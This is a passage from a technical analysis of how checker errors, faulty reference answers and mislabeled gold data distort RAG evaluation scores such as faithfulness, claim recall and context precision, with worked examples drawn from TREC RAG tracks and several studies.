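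Ji and colleagues' self-knowledge score gives an idea of the size of this problem. It is the share of claims that their checker accepts when given no passages, and it ranged from 20.0% to 32.7%, depending on the generator and the question set. An empty text supports nothing, so under a strict definition each of these acceptances is false. If the checker accepted claims at the same rate when given irrelevant passages, its specificity would be only about 0.67 to 0.80.

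A checker can also miss a qualification that is in the text. In a second version of Ji and colleagues' aspirin example, the claim is that aspirin is recommended for fever in children with viral infections. The evidence retrieved in the first version was incomplete, but this snippet mentions Reye's syndrome, with the words "avoid aspirin". The text checker still gave the claim a 93% probability of being entailed, apparently because the snippet also calls aspirin effective for reducing fever.

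Checkers that output probabilities need a threshold for accepting a claim. Raising the threshold increases specificity but lowers sensitivity, so the checker rejects more unsupported claims but also more supported ones. A higher threshold wouldn't have helped much here, because the aspirin claim passes even at 0.9.

### How checker errors change faithfulness

Suppose a RAG system's answers contain many claims and the chunks support a share F of them. The checker accepts most of the supported claims, and by mistake it also accepts some of the others. The expected score is the sum of the two groups:

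measured faithfulness = sensitivity × F + (1 − specificity) × (1 − F)

Take a checker with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and two systems with 1,000 claims each.

| | System with F = 0.95 | System with F = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims accepted | 855 of 950 | 540 of 600 |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 15 of 50 | 120 of 400 |
| Measured faithfulness | 0.87 | 0.66 |

The better system's score falls by eight points and the worse one's rises by six, so the gap between them shrinks from 35 points to 21. In general, the checker multiplies the gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.6 here. A real improvement of five points would show up as three, and on a small test set it might be indistinguishable from noise.

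The bias changes sign where the false acceptances and false rejections cancel out:

(1 − specificity) × (1 − F) = (1 − sensitivity) × F

For this checker, the solution is F = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. It scores systems above 0.75 too low and those below it too high. A perfectly faithful system would score 0.90, and one that invented everything would score 0.30. A developer trying to raise a score from 0.88 to 0.95 therefore can't succeed with this checker. An audit can use estimates of both error rates to calculate F from the measured score.

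The expected scores rank the systems correctly as long as the error rates are the same for every system and sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. But the error rates may well differ. Suppose system A rewords its sources and system B copies sentences from them, so the checker recognises 85% of A's supported claims and 95% of B's. Specificity is 0.80 for both.

| | True faithfulness | Sensitivity | Measured faithfulness |
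|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| System B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The less faithful system now leads by five points. The same could happen if one system's fabricated claims were more plausible than the other's, so that the checker missed them more often. Checkers' performance varies widely with the material. In Si and colleagues' tests, MiniCheck scored 91.0 on one dataset and 70.0 on another. It is therefore risky to apply error rates from a published benchmark, or to assume that a checker has the same error rates on two quite different generators.

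### Many chances to accept a wrong claim

Under an "any" rule, a single acceptance by the checker is enough for a positive result. Context precision always applies this rule across the reference claims, and claim recall applies it across the chunks when the checker reads them separately. More comparisons give the checker more chances to make a wrong acceptance that changes the result.

Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 3% of the claim–chunk pairs that it should reject, and its errors are independent. The evaluator counts a chunk as relevant if the checker accepts at least one of its pairs, so an irrelevant chunk tested against 10 reference claims has a 26% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) of being counted as relevant. Similarly, a reference claim that is missing from all 20 retrieved chunks has a 46% chance (1 − 0.97²⁰) of being counted as found.

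If 4 of the 20 chunks are relevant and the chunks contain 6 of the 10 reference claims, context precision should be 0.20 and claim recall 0.60. A checker that accepts every supported claim but also wrongly accepts 3% of the claim-chunk pairs it should reject would raise the expected scores to 0.41 and 0.78, making the retriever look much better than it is. The checker's error rate on those pairs would have to be about 0.26% to keep the chance of marking a missing claim as found below 5%.

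The rule also raises the faithfulness score if the checker compares answer claims with one chunk at a time. Specificity would fall from 0.97 for one chunk to 0.54 for a set of 20. Sensitivity would rise slightly, because the checker may miss the chunk that supports a claim but wrongly accept another. If one chunk supports the claim and the checker recognises this 90% of the time, the claim passes 94% of the time.

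But errors are rarely independent. The checker may wrongly accept a claim that sounds true whatever text it is checked against, and a chunk that covers the right subject vaguely may seem to support many claims. In the next table, the average error rate is still 3%, but the errors are concentrated in a tenth of the claims or a tenth of the chunks, where the checker wrongly accepts 30% of pairs.

| Where the errors occur | Irrelevant chunk called relevant | Missing claim called found |
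|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, independently | 26% | 46% |
| In a tenth of the claims | 26% | 10% |
| In a tenth of the chunks | 10% | 46% |

When the checker wrongly accepts the same tempting claims repeatedly, its errors damage claim recall less than independent errors would, because repeating a mistake about a claim does no further harm. Context precision doesn't benefit in this way, since each chunk is still checked against ten different claims. Errors concentrated on tempting chunks have the reverse effect: they do less damage to context precision, but claim recall doesn't benefit. A developer who knows only the average error rate therefore can't calculate the bias in either score.

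The 3% may be too optimistic if it comes from an easy test. In *Little Brains, Big Feats*, Baturova, Bruches and colleagues (2026) made negative examples for their judge models by combining a question, an answer and a context from different datasets. Almost any model can detect that mismatch. A retriever picks chunks because they resemble the question, so the irrelevant ones in a real evaluation are much harder to reject. A better test uses chunks that the retriever returned but that a person has found not to support the claim.

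Joining the chunks avoids the multiplication for claim recall and faithfulness, because the checker makes one decision per claim. That decision may be less reliable, since a longer text contains more material that resembles the claim and makes the evidence easier to miss. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, tried giving GPT-4o several passages at once and had the impression that it did better with one at a time, but they don't report figures.

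Context precision still needs a label for each chunk, and a possible compromise is to ask for evidence. Ji and colleagues have GPT-4.1 support each verdict of "entailed" or "contradicted" by naming a passage and quoting up to 25 words from it. A program can then check that the quotation appears in that passage. This catches invented quotations, but not cases where the checker misreads a real one.

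### High accuracy, weak labels

Ji and colleagues' text checker combines four medical models trained to imitate GPT-4.1. Each model gives a probability for each of the three labels. The checker weights each probability by the model's F1 for that label on a development set, so a model that is good at detecting contradictions counts more towards the contradiction total. It then chooses the label with the highest weighted total.

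The combined checker agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.4% of claims, but its F1 differs greatly between labels.

| Label | F1 |
|---|---|
| Entailed | 52.8 |
| Neutral | 95.0 |
| Contradicted | 41.3 |

The accuracy is high because most of the test claims must have been neutral. If precision and recall are about equal for each label, the figures fit a test set in which roughly 84% of the claims are neutral. A program that labelled every claim neutral would then be about 84% accurate, almost as accurate as the checker, but it would give every answer a faithfulness score of zero. One of the combination's four members, PMC-LLaMA-13B, was better at identifying contradictions than the combination itself, with an F1 of 53.1 for that label.

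These figures can't go straight into the formula for measured faithfulness, because F1 mixes two kinds of error. An F1 of 52.8 for entailed claims could mean a sensitivity of 0.53 and a precision of 0.53, or a sensitivity of 0.90 and a precision of 0.37. The first checker would make a faithful system look dreadful and the second would accept many unsupported claims. Anyone who publishes a checker should report its full table of correct and predicted labels, from which a reader can calculate all of these rates. (The paper's macro-F1, 60.5, should also be the average of the three scores above, but their average is 63.0.)

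As with extraction, these scores measure agreement with GPT-4.1, which isn't the same as being right.

### When two checkers disagree

To see how much depends on the choice of teacher, Ji and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o label the same pairs of claim and evidence. They report the share of identical labels and Cohen's kappa, which corrects that share for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

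Chance agreement is how often two checkers would agree if each assigned its labels at random, in its usual proportions. If both label 90% of claims neutral, chance agreement is at least 81%. Kappa is negative when two checkers agree less often than they would by chance.

| Question set | Kappa | Identical labels |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 0.84 | 96.2% |
| MedQuAD | 0.74 | 91.9% |
| LiveQA | 0.53 | 68.9% |
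| MedRedQA | 0.13 | 32.1% |

Agreement is good on questions based on research abstracts but falls to a kappa of 0.13, with three labels, on MedRedQA, where people describe their symptoms on Reddit. Ji and colleagues rightly advise caution with absolute scores on that set. At that level of agreement, a faithfulness score depends about as much on the checker as on the generator.

Much of the disagreement seems to concern contradictions. For answers generated by Med42-Llama3-8B, GPT-4.1 labelled 48.0% of claims contradicted and 20.0% neutral, while GPT-4o labelled 4.5% contradicted and 81.5% neutral. Merging these labels into "unsupported" would hide most of that difference, so developers who need only a faithfulness score have a practical reason to use just two labels, "supported" and "unsupported". The scores would still differ, at 32.0% from GPT-4.1 and 14.0% from GPT-4o.

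The paper's other MedRedQA score for this generator, the 82.4% mentioned earlier, isn't good evidence of what a change of checker does, because it could also reflect different passages or a mistake in the table. It comes from the full tool, with the student models and the knowledge graph. The retrieved text may have been different too. The paper describes two ways of getting passages for MedRedQA, searching an index and using contexts supplied with the dataset, but doesn't specify which scores used which. Context precision was 42.7% in the full tool's results and 11.2% in GPT-4.1's. Some of the full tool's PubMedQA scores also match GPT-4o's to the last decimal, although the table names GPT-4.1 as the teacher.

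*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison from outside medicine. It examines Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes answers from Reddit comments. On the same 2,000 claims, MiniCheck judged 28.8% unsupported and a prompted language model judged 11.0% unsupported. Both rejected 8.7% of the claims and at least one rejected 31.1%, so they agreed on 77.6%. Chance alone would give 66.5% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.33.

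The study treats neither checker as correct and focuses on the 8.7% of claims that both rejected. This is a reasonable way to find likely errors, but 8.7% isn't a safe lower limit on the true rate of unsupported claims, since both checkers can be wrong about the same claim. The ranking of subjects varied less between checkers than the rates did. Finance had the highest rate of unsupported claims under both, at 37.5% and 13.5%.

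Models also seem to agree more about support than about relevance. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), six models judged 624 pairs of a claim and a cited source. They were not unanimous on factual support in 115 cases and on relevance in 263. They split most often over sources that covered the right subject but contradicted the claim. Ru and colleagues' definition of a relevant chunk avoids this confusion because the only criterion is whether the chunk entails a reference claim.

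### People and models in the TREC tracks

The largest comparison between human and automatic support labels comes from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST. In the 2024 RAG track, Thakur and colleagues collected nearly 11,000 human judgments on answers from 45 system submissions. NIST's assessors and GPT-4o each judged whether the first passage cited by a sentence gave it full, partial or no support. The partial label is needed because a sentence can contain several claims. It differs from neutral, which applies to a single claim that the text doesn't settle.

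For 22 topics, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels and agreed with them 56% of the time. For another 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, and agreement was 72%. The difference in topics may explain part of the increase, but some of it probably came from assessors accepting a label they would not have chosen themselves.

We can estimate GPT-4o's error rates for the first 22 topics from the published counts if we assume the human assessors' labels are correct and count only full support as support. The assessors gave full support to 40.8% of sentences, GPT-4o gave it to 46.1%, and both gave it to 30.4%.

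- Sensitivity = 30.4 ÷ 40.8 = 0.74
- Specificity = 1 − (46.1 − 30.4) ÷ (100 − 40.8) = 0.73

With these rates, measured scores are too high when F is below about 0.51 and too low when it is above, which fits the slightly inflated score at 0.41. A system with a true score of 0.95 would get about 0.72. Measured differences between systems would be about half the true differences.

GPT-4o may be better than these rates suggest, because it was scored against the assessors' labels and the assessors made mistakes too. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 cases where the assessor and GPT-4o disagreed. For the topics labelled from scratch, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. If this person was right, and the labels were also right wherever the assessor and GPT-4o agreed, a rough estimate is that GPT-4o was correct on about 78% of sentences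 and the assessors on about 70%.

The assessors and GPT-4o made different kinds of mistakes. Assessors overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. One marked "no support" for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. Assessors also sometimes accepted unsupported sentences. Thakur and colleagues suspect they were relying on memory, a fault Peisakhovsky and colleagues found in language models. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, confused similar terms such as "police" and "security specialists", or marked a sentence as partially supported because the passage was on the same theme.

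A second model is a poor substitute for a second person when checking labels. On the disputed sentences from the first 22 topics, the open model Llama-3.1-405B agreed with GPT-4o at a kappa of 0.60, compared with −0.20 for the assessors. Both models rated about half of the disputed sentences as partially supported, whereas the assessors rated 47% as unsupported. Models that label so similarly are likely to make some of the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right.

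GPT-4o did much better at ranking systems than at labelling sentences. Thakur and colleagues compared its ranking with people's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Tau was above 0.79, so GPT-4o and people put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. Scores for one system on one topic varied far more.

The 2025 track kept the three grades and still judged only the first citation, but replaced GPT-4o with the open model GPT-OSS 120B, as Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. It also compared human judgments of whether retrieved passages were relevant with automatic judgments from a group of models. The pattern was similar. The same two systems came first and second with both sets of judgments, and the overall rankings were close,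 but results for individual questions were much noisier. Automatic labels like these can help a developer choose between two retrievers after a few hundred questions, but they are a weak basis for deciding whether a particular answer is safe to show a user.

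## Reference answers and gold labels

Claim recall and context precision compare the retrieved chunks with a reference answer, which they treat as "complete and correct", in the words of Ru and colleagues. A fault in that answer makes retrieval look better or worse than it is, even if the checker makes no mistakes. The gold labels that developers use to test the checker can also be wrong.

### How a faulty reference answer changes the scores

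Suppose a correct reference answer has ten claims. The retriever returns ten chunks, which together contain eight of the claims. Five of the chunks are relevant. In the next table, the chunks stay the same and only the reference answer changes.

| Reference answer | Claim recall | Context precision |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 8/10 = 0.80 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Has two extra claims that the corpus (the document collection) doesn't contain | 8/12 = 0.67 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
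| Has two extra background facts that many chunks repeat | 10/12 = 0.83 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Omits a needed fact that the retriever missed | 8/9 = 0.89 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Omits a needed fact that the retriever found | 7/9 = 0.78 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Gives the old version of a fact when the retriever found the new one | 7/10 = 0.70 | 4/10 = 0.40 |

(In the last two rows, one chunk is relevant only because of the fact in question. The background facts appear in three chunks that were otherwise irrelevant.)

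If a reference answer omits a needed fact, the divisor of claim recall no longer includes that fact, so the score can go up or down. Context precision can only fall or stay the same, because a chunk that holds the omitted fact and no other reference claim now counts as irrelevant. As in the library example, tuning for context precision would then remove evidence that users need.

Outdated reference answers can reverse a comparison between retrievers. Suppose the library extends its laptop loans from seven days to 14, but the reference answer still gives seven. A retriever that finds the new page loses credit on both scores. If the old page is still in the corpus, a retriever that returns it keeps its scores of 0.80 and 0.50, although it would lead the chatbot to give the wrong loan period.

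A checker with three labels makes such cases easier to find. If a retrieved chunk contradicts a reference claim, one of them is probably wrong or out of date, and a person can often tell which by reading both. A checker with two labels groups these claims with facts that the retriever missed.

### Facts that the corpus doesn't contain

Low claim recall can mean that the retriever missed the evidence or that there was none to find. In the second row of the table, the retriever found 8 of 12 claims. If the corpus contains ten of them, no retriever could score above 10/12, or 0.83. For a single question:

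claim recall = (claims in the corpus ÷ all reference claims) × (claims retrieved ÷ claims in the corpus)

Here the product is 10/12 × 8/10 = 0.67. Only the 8/10 depends on the retriever, and it is the retriever's score against the correct reference answer. Raising the 10/12 would require new documents.

Ji and colleagues reported claim recall of 97.9% on PubMedQA and 14.6% on MedRedQA, with GPT-4.1 as the checker and Med42-Llama3-8B as the generator. In PubMedQA, the reference answer is the conclusion of a research abstract and the rest of the abstract serves as context, so the evidence is almost certain to be available. In MedRedQA, the reference answers are clinicians' replies to people on Reddit. Research abstracts may contain very little of what a doctor tells one particular patient, and a better retriever couldn't fix that. The low score on MedRedQA could therefore come from a poor retriever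 or an unsuitable corpus.

To find the highest attainable recall, an evaluator has to look for every reference claim in the whole corpus. This is easy when the corpus is small. In the novels part of Ru and colleagues' benchmark, each question concerns one book, and the retriever searches only that book. A novel of 100,000 tokens splits into about 400 chunks at their settings, so checking ten claims against every chunk takes about 4,000 comparisons.

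Their technology corpus has 638,509 documents, so checking ten claims against every document would take about 6.4 million comparisons. At the price Si and colleagues report for their trained checker, that would cost more than $500 per question. The results would also be unreliable, because even a checker that wrongly accepted only one pair in 100,000 would match each claim missing from the corpus to about six documents.

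A method that takes less work is to use each missing claim as a search query, preferably with two or more different retrievers, run the checker on the top few hundred results, and have a person confirm the passages it marks as supporting the claim. This gives a lower bound on the attainable recall, because the search can also miss supporting passages. The evaluator can then sort the reference claims into those the retriever found, those it missed and those that seem to be absent from the corpus.

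The number of retrieved chunks, k, also limits recall. If the evidence for ten claims is spread over eight chunks and k is 5, even a perfect retriever will miss some of it. When Ru and colleagues increased k from 5 to 20 with the same corpus and reference answers, claim recall rose from 61.5% to 77.6%.

Shrinking a corpus to save money can also change the attainable recall. Ru and colleagues did this for their biomedical and science questions, where each original collection had over a million documents. For the biomedical set, they kept the top 400 documents that the keyword retriever BM25 found for each question, plus those that annotators had marked as relevant. BM25 should score about the same on the smaller corpus, because its top results were all kept. E5-Mistral, which compares vectors, loses documents that it would have ranked highly but BM25 didn't. Some of those might have contained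 reference claims and others would only have been distractions, so the direction of the bias is unclear. For the science questions, they kept the top 200 documents from each retriever, which is fairer to both.

### Reference answers lengthened by a model

Many question sets come with answers of a few words, which are too short to test a system that writes paragraphs. Ru and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 expand the answers in seven of their ten domains. Those seven domains supply 3,280 of the 4,162 questions. For each question, GPT-4 received the question, the short answers that people had marked and the passages they came from. RefChecker then compared the claims in each long answer with those passages, and the researchers kept an answer only if the passages entailed every claim.

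This filter solves the corpus problem, because the evidence for every reference claim should be in the corpus. But expansion ties the reference answer to particular passages. One question in the benchmark is whether it's safe to eat a day-old peanut butter sandwich. Suppose the short answer is yes, and the passage adds that the sandwich keeps better in a sealed bag. If GPT-4 includes that detail in the reference answer, a retriever that finds only a different passage saying the sandwich is safe gets a claim recall of 1/2, even though that passage answers the question.

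The filter may also make the benchmark easier. RefChecker supplies the scoring method too, so the filter has probably removed questions whose claims the checker has trouble recognising. Claim recall could then be higher than it would be on unfiltered reference answers.

The version of GPT-4 that wrote the long answers is also one of the four generators in the study. It may include the same details from a passage both times, which would raise its answer recall but not the retrieval scores. A developer can check for this by comparing the generators separately on questions with human-written reference answers.

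### Several valid answers to one question

When annotators had marked more than one short answer, Ru and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to pick the best ones and merge them. This works if a good response needs all the merged answers, but often one is enough.

Suppose a visitor asks the library chatbot how to renew a laptop loan. The website explains how to renew online, in three claims, and by phone, in two. The retriever finds only the phone instructions. If one reference answer merges both methods, claim recall is 2/5, or 0.40. If each method has its own reference answer, recall is 0/3 for online and 2/2 for phone, and taking the higher score gives 1.0. The higher score is right here because the visitor can renew the loan with the phone instructions alone. For context precision, a chunk should count as relevant if it entails a claim from either answer.

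If the visitor had asked for every way to renew a loan, the merged answer would be correct and 0.40 would be a fair score. Whoever writes the reference answers has to decide for each question whether a merged answer is correct, because the checker receives only a list of claims.

### Extracting the reference claims once

An extractor can split the same reference answer into a different number of claims each time it runs, which changes the denominator of claim recall. In the library example, the chunks entailed four of the five reference claims. If a second run combines the library card and the age limit into one claim, recall drops from 4/5 to 3/4, even though the retriever is the same.

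Something like this may have happened in Ji and colleagues' experiments. They changed the generator but kept the retrieval settings fixed, so the reference claims and claim recall should have stayed the same. The table shows their MedRedQA results with GPT-4.1 as the checker.

| Generator | Reference claims per question | Claim recall |
|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 5.81 | 16.2% |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 5.80 | 14.6% |
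| Meditron3-8B | 7.71 | 14.5% |
| PMC-LLaMA-13B | 9.23 | 14.4% |

The simplest explanation for the middle column is that each run extracted the reference claims again, though the runs may also have covered different questions. Repeated extraction doesn't fully explain the differences in recall, because claim recall on MedQuAD ranged from 61.5% to 65.7% even though the average was 10.20 reference claims with every generator. The checker may have judged the same claims differently from run to run.

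An evaluator should extract the reference claims once, have a person correct the list, and use the same list for every system, so that a difference between two systems' scores can't come from a new extraction. The list can still contain mistakes, and an outdated claim will still raise the score of a retriever that returns old pages. Storing the source passage and date with each claim makes outdated claims easier to find later. If someone corrects the list, the evaluator has to rescore the older systems too, which is easy as long as their retrieved chunks are still on file.

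### Weighting claims by importance

Claim recall gives the laptop's late fee the same weight as the rule that borrowers need a library card. The TREC RAG tracks separate essential facts from useful ones by labeling nuggets, which are facts that a good answer should contain. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) takes its definition from a 2003 TREC track, where a nugget was a fact that an assessor could mark as present in or absent from a response. Assessors called a nugget vital if a response had to contain it to be good. The RAG tracks label the remaining nuggets "okay".

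Weighted claim recall is the total weight of the claims found divided by the total weight of all reference claims. Suppose four of ten reference claims are vital and six are okay, and two retrievers each find eight. Both have an unweighted recall of 0.8, but if vital claims weigh more, a retriever that finds more of them has higher weighted recall.

| Scoring rule | Retriever that misses two okay claims | Retriever that misses two vital claims |
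|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Vital 1, okay 0.5 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Vital claims only | 4/4 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |

According to *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026), the 2026 track used the half weights to score retrieval. A common measure for generated answers is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports, which is answer recall restricted to vital claims. It is undefined for a question with no vital nuggets. Two of the 25 questions with human-written nuggets in 2026 had no vital ones and apparently counted as 0, so a perfect system could average only 23/25, or 0.92.

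The nuggets in the 2025 track came from documents that participants' systems had retrieved. As Upadhyay and colleagues explain, four language models each extracted nuggets from the documents judged at least related to the question, and GPT-4.1 merged the lists. In two of the scoring methods, NIST assessors then rewrote nuggets, split complex ones and changed their importance. All these nuggets should be in the corpus. But a fact missing from all the judged documents can't become a nugget, so a new retriever that finds it gets no credit for it.

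The 2026 scores depended heavily on whether people or a program wrote the list of nuggets. The organisers scored each answer to the same 25 questions against both kinds of list. They used GPT-6.1 Sol in both cases to check whether the answer contained each nugget, so only the list changed. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026) report in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* that the median system's coverage of vital nuggets was 0.488 with the human list and 0.155 with the automatic one. The next table adds three of their systems and the one from Irankhah and colleagues.

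| System | Human-written nuggets | Automatic nuggets |
|---|---|---|
| brief-hybrid (writes with GPT-5.6-Sol) | 0.691 | 0.644 |
| facets (writes with GPT-5.6-Luna) | 0.627 | 0.390 |
| owa-glm5 (writes with the open model GLM-5) | 0.550 | 0.288 |
| DMLabRAGMerge (assembles extracted claims) | 0.461 | 0.077 |

These four systems rank in the same order with both lists, but the gaps between their scores are very different. The gap between brief-hybrid and owa-glm5 is 14 points with one list and 36 with the other. A developer deciding whether the better system is worth four times the cost per answer could reach opposite conclusions depending on the list.

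It isn't clear why the automatic list was so much harder. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) reports that automatic lists in the 2024 track had about 18 nuggets per topic, compared with about 14 for lists that people had written or edited, and that people used the label "vital" more sparingly. Long lists favor long answers, and Zendel and colleagues found that answer length correlated more strongly with coverage in the batch of questions with automatic nuggets (0.72) than in the batch with human rubrics (0.42). But DMLabRAGMerge wrote the longest answers in the table, averaging 996 words, and did worst. And in 2025, most systems scored slightly higher with automatic nuggets than with the edited versions.

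Another possible cause is that the systems and the list came from similar models. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) points out that a capable RAG system can reproduce or approximate nuggets that a language model wrote. Zendel and colleagues had four systems that wrote with GPT-5.6-Sol, and all four kept most of their score under the automatic list. They also wrote longer reports than the team's other three systems, so these results can't separate the two explanations.

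Retrieval scores also change with the list of nuggets. The documents returned by Irankhah and colleagues' retriever had a weighted recall of 0.910 for human-written nuggets and 0.687 for automatic ones. The same retriever found only 11.8% of the documents that counted as relevant over 82 questions. Many of the documents it missed probably repeated facts it had already retrieved, since an estimated 39.6% of the documents in this corpus have a duplicate. Recall of facts is the more useful figure for a system that has to answer questions.

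People also disagree with models about whether an answer contains a nugget. In 2025, NIST assessors and GPT-4.1 both checked answers from 20 systems against the edited nuggets. GPT-4.1 scored every system higher than the assessors did, and its average coverage of vital nuggets was about 0.34, compared with their 0.25.

A careful list of vital items can still leave out what readers value. On another 17 questions in 2026, assessors compared whole answers side by side and favored owa-glm5 over sol-research-first, another of Zendel and colleagues' systems, on 13. Yet owa-glm5 covered a slightly smaller share of the vital items in the human-written rubrics (0.853 against 0.892). On a question about school safety, it covered a quarter of the vital items but won 13 of its 14 comparisons. Its reports were easier to read on all 17 questions, but the researchers found no link between the size of that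 advantage and the assessors' preferences.

### What wrong gold labels do to a checker's score

Developers usually test a checker by counting how often it agrees with gold labels. Suppose the checker is right about 95% of claims, 10% of the gold labels are wrong, and the errors are independent. With two possible labels, they agree when both are right and when both are wrong:

agreement = 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

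A perfect checker would score 0.90, and one that is right 85% of the time would score 0.78. A checker that is right 95% of the time would still rank above the 85% checker, but by eight points instead of ten.

If the errors aren't independent, the order can change. If all of the first checker's errors fall on claims with wrong gold labels, its agreement rises to 0.95; if they all fall on other claims, it drops to 0.85. A model that learned from labels of the same kind and copied their mistakes exactly would have an agreement of 1.00, ten points higher than a perfect checker, although it is right only 90% of the time.

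Wrong labels distort the measured rate for the rarer class most. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are truly supported, and annotators mislabel 5% of each group. They label 140 claims "unsupported", made up of 45 supported claims and 95 of the 100 unsupported ones. A perfect checker rejects only the 95 that are truly unsupported, so its measured specificity is 95/140, or 0.68. Its measured sensitivity is 0.99. A developer who used these rates to correct a faithfulness score would be adjusting for errors the checker never made.

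### Mislabeled and ambiguous examples

A label error rate of 10% is realistic. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets, including RAGTruth, in *Verifying the Verifiers*. Each example pairs a statement with a document and has a human label for whether the document supports the statement. Four language models judged every example and explained their verdicts. When a verdict differed from the human label, three more model judges assessed the explanation. People then read the 344 examples where the explanation passed all three.

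| Result of the human review | Examples |
|---|---|
| The original label was wrong | 117 |
| The example was ambiguous | 159 |
| The model was wrong | 68 |

The model was clearly wrong in only a fifth of these disputes. Wrong and ambiguous labels made up 16% of the whole collection, and the true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed examples where all the models agreed with the label. The corrections mostly reduced the number of unsupported examples, which fell from 869 to 693, while supported ones rose slightly, from 872 to 897. A checker that correctly accepted the disputed statements would have appeared too lenient when scored against the original labels.

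Most of the ambiguity came from context the document left out (38%) or from wording with more than one meaning (30%). Another 20% depended on outside knowledge. For example, a document about Manchester United may support a statement about the "Red Devils", but only for a reader who knows the club's nickname. About 10% involved how exact a number had to be, such as whether "1,000" is acceptable when the document has 1000.3. The two people who reviewed each of these examples agreed on only 52.4% before a second round of review.

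Cleaning the data changed the ranking of nine checkers. MiniCheck, the small trained model, had been second with a macro-F1 of 73.4, just ahead of OpenAI's o1 with 72.7. On the cleaned examples, o1 rose to second with 85.4 and MiniCheck fell to fifth with 81.2. MiniCheck had ranked higher partly because of the ambiguous examples, where it matched the original labels much more often than o1 (30.9 against 9.4).

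The cleaning method may have favored large language models. An example could lose its label only if such a model disagreed with it, so mistakes the models shared with the annotators stayed in the data. Seo and colleagues left the four models that flagged the examples out of the ranking, but o1 and some of the other ranked models are closely related to those four. MiniCheck's fall is therefore good evidence that labels affect rankings, but weaker evidence that MiniCheck is the worse checker. Reviewing a random sample of the examples no model flagged would help settle this.

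Ambiguous examples need separate treatment, because counting either label as wrong is arbitrary. An evaluator can exclude them from a checker's accuracy and report how many there were. If the evaluation needs a fixed rule, such as accepting rounded numbers, the checker should get the same rule as the annotators. Worked examples in the prompt can convey the rule well. In Seo and colleagues' tests, adding nine of them improved 11 of the 12 language models.

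Peisakhovsky and colleagues found the opposite problem, labels that missed errors, when they prepared their set of summaries. They started from an existing dataset in which people had explained what was wrong with each summary, then reviewed further errors suggested by a language model. The number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, and 128 of the 500 summaries that the dataset had marked as consistent turned out to contain at least one.

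Labels that omit errors like these lower the scores of the best checkers. A checker that found all 2,131 errors and nothing else would have had a precision of 76% against the old labels, because 504 of its findings would have counted as false alarms. A checker that found only the original 1,627 would have had a perfect score. The new list may also be incomplete, because it contains only errors that a person or the language model noticed.

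These annotators had been too lenient, whereas the labels that Seo and colleagues corrected were mostly too strict. Peisakhovsky and colleagues looked mainly for errors that others had missed, while Seo and colleagues reviewed disputes in both directions. A developer therefore can't assume that an unfamiliar set of labels will be too lenient or too strict.

### Correct labels for a different criterion

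Gold labels can also be accurate but measure the wrong property. Valjakka and colleagues labeled 900 answers for factual correctness, three for each of 300 general-knowledge questions. They then tested seven language models as judges, using one prompt about whether the reference answer supported each answer and another about factual correctness.

GPT-5.4 disagreed with the human labels on 144 of the 300 answers from Mistral-7B when given the prompt about support. In all 144 cases, it reported a hallucination where the annotator had found none. It disagreed on 57 answers when given the prompt about correctness. Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed on 46 with the support prompt and 44 with the correctness prompt.

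These labels make GPT-5.4 look useless with the first prompt and Claude look good. But many of GPT-5.4's "errors" may have been correct rejections of true but unsupported details, and Claude may have departed from its instructions. The study has no labels for whether the answers were supported, so it can't show whether this happened. For a RAG developer who wants to measure faithfulness, these labels could make the better checker look worse.

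The labels also limit what the study can show about factual correctness. All 900 labels come from one annotator, and a second person independently labeled 300 of the same answers. Their kappa of 0.81 corresponds to agreement on roughly 90% of the answers, so if both made independent errors at the same rate, each was wrong about 5% of the time. GPT-5.4, with the prompt about correctness, agreed with the first annotator on 89% of the answers from Llama-3-8B. That is close to the agreement between the two annotators, so the labels aren't accurate enough to determine whether the remaining disagreements are mostly GPT-5.4's mistakes or the annotator's.

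## Reading the three scores together

A developer with all three scores usually wants to know which part of the system to repair. The next table lists the eight combinations of high and low scores. "High" and "low" are meaningful only in comparison with another version of the same system on the same questions, because a retriever can score very differently on different material. In Ru and colleagues' tests, BM25's claim recall was 86.3% on questions about writing and 57.8% on questions about AI research.

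| Faithfulness | Claim recall | Context precision | Likely fault | Measurement error that looks the same | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | None visible, though the answer may leave facts out | The checker accepts too much | Compare the claims with chunks from other questions, which should support almost none |
| High | High | Low | The retriever returns a lot of irrelevant text, which the generator ignores | The evidence spans several chunks, or the reference answer omits needed facts | Remove the "irrelevant" chunks and see whether the answers get worse |
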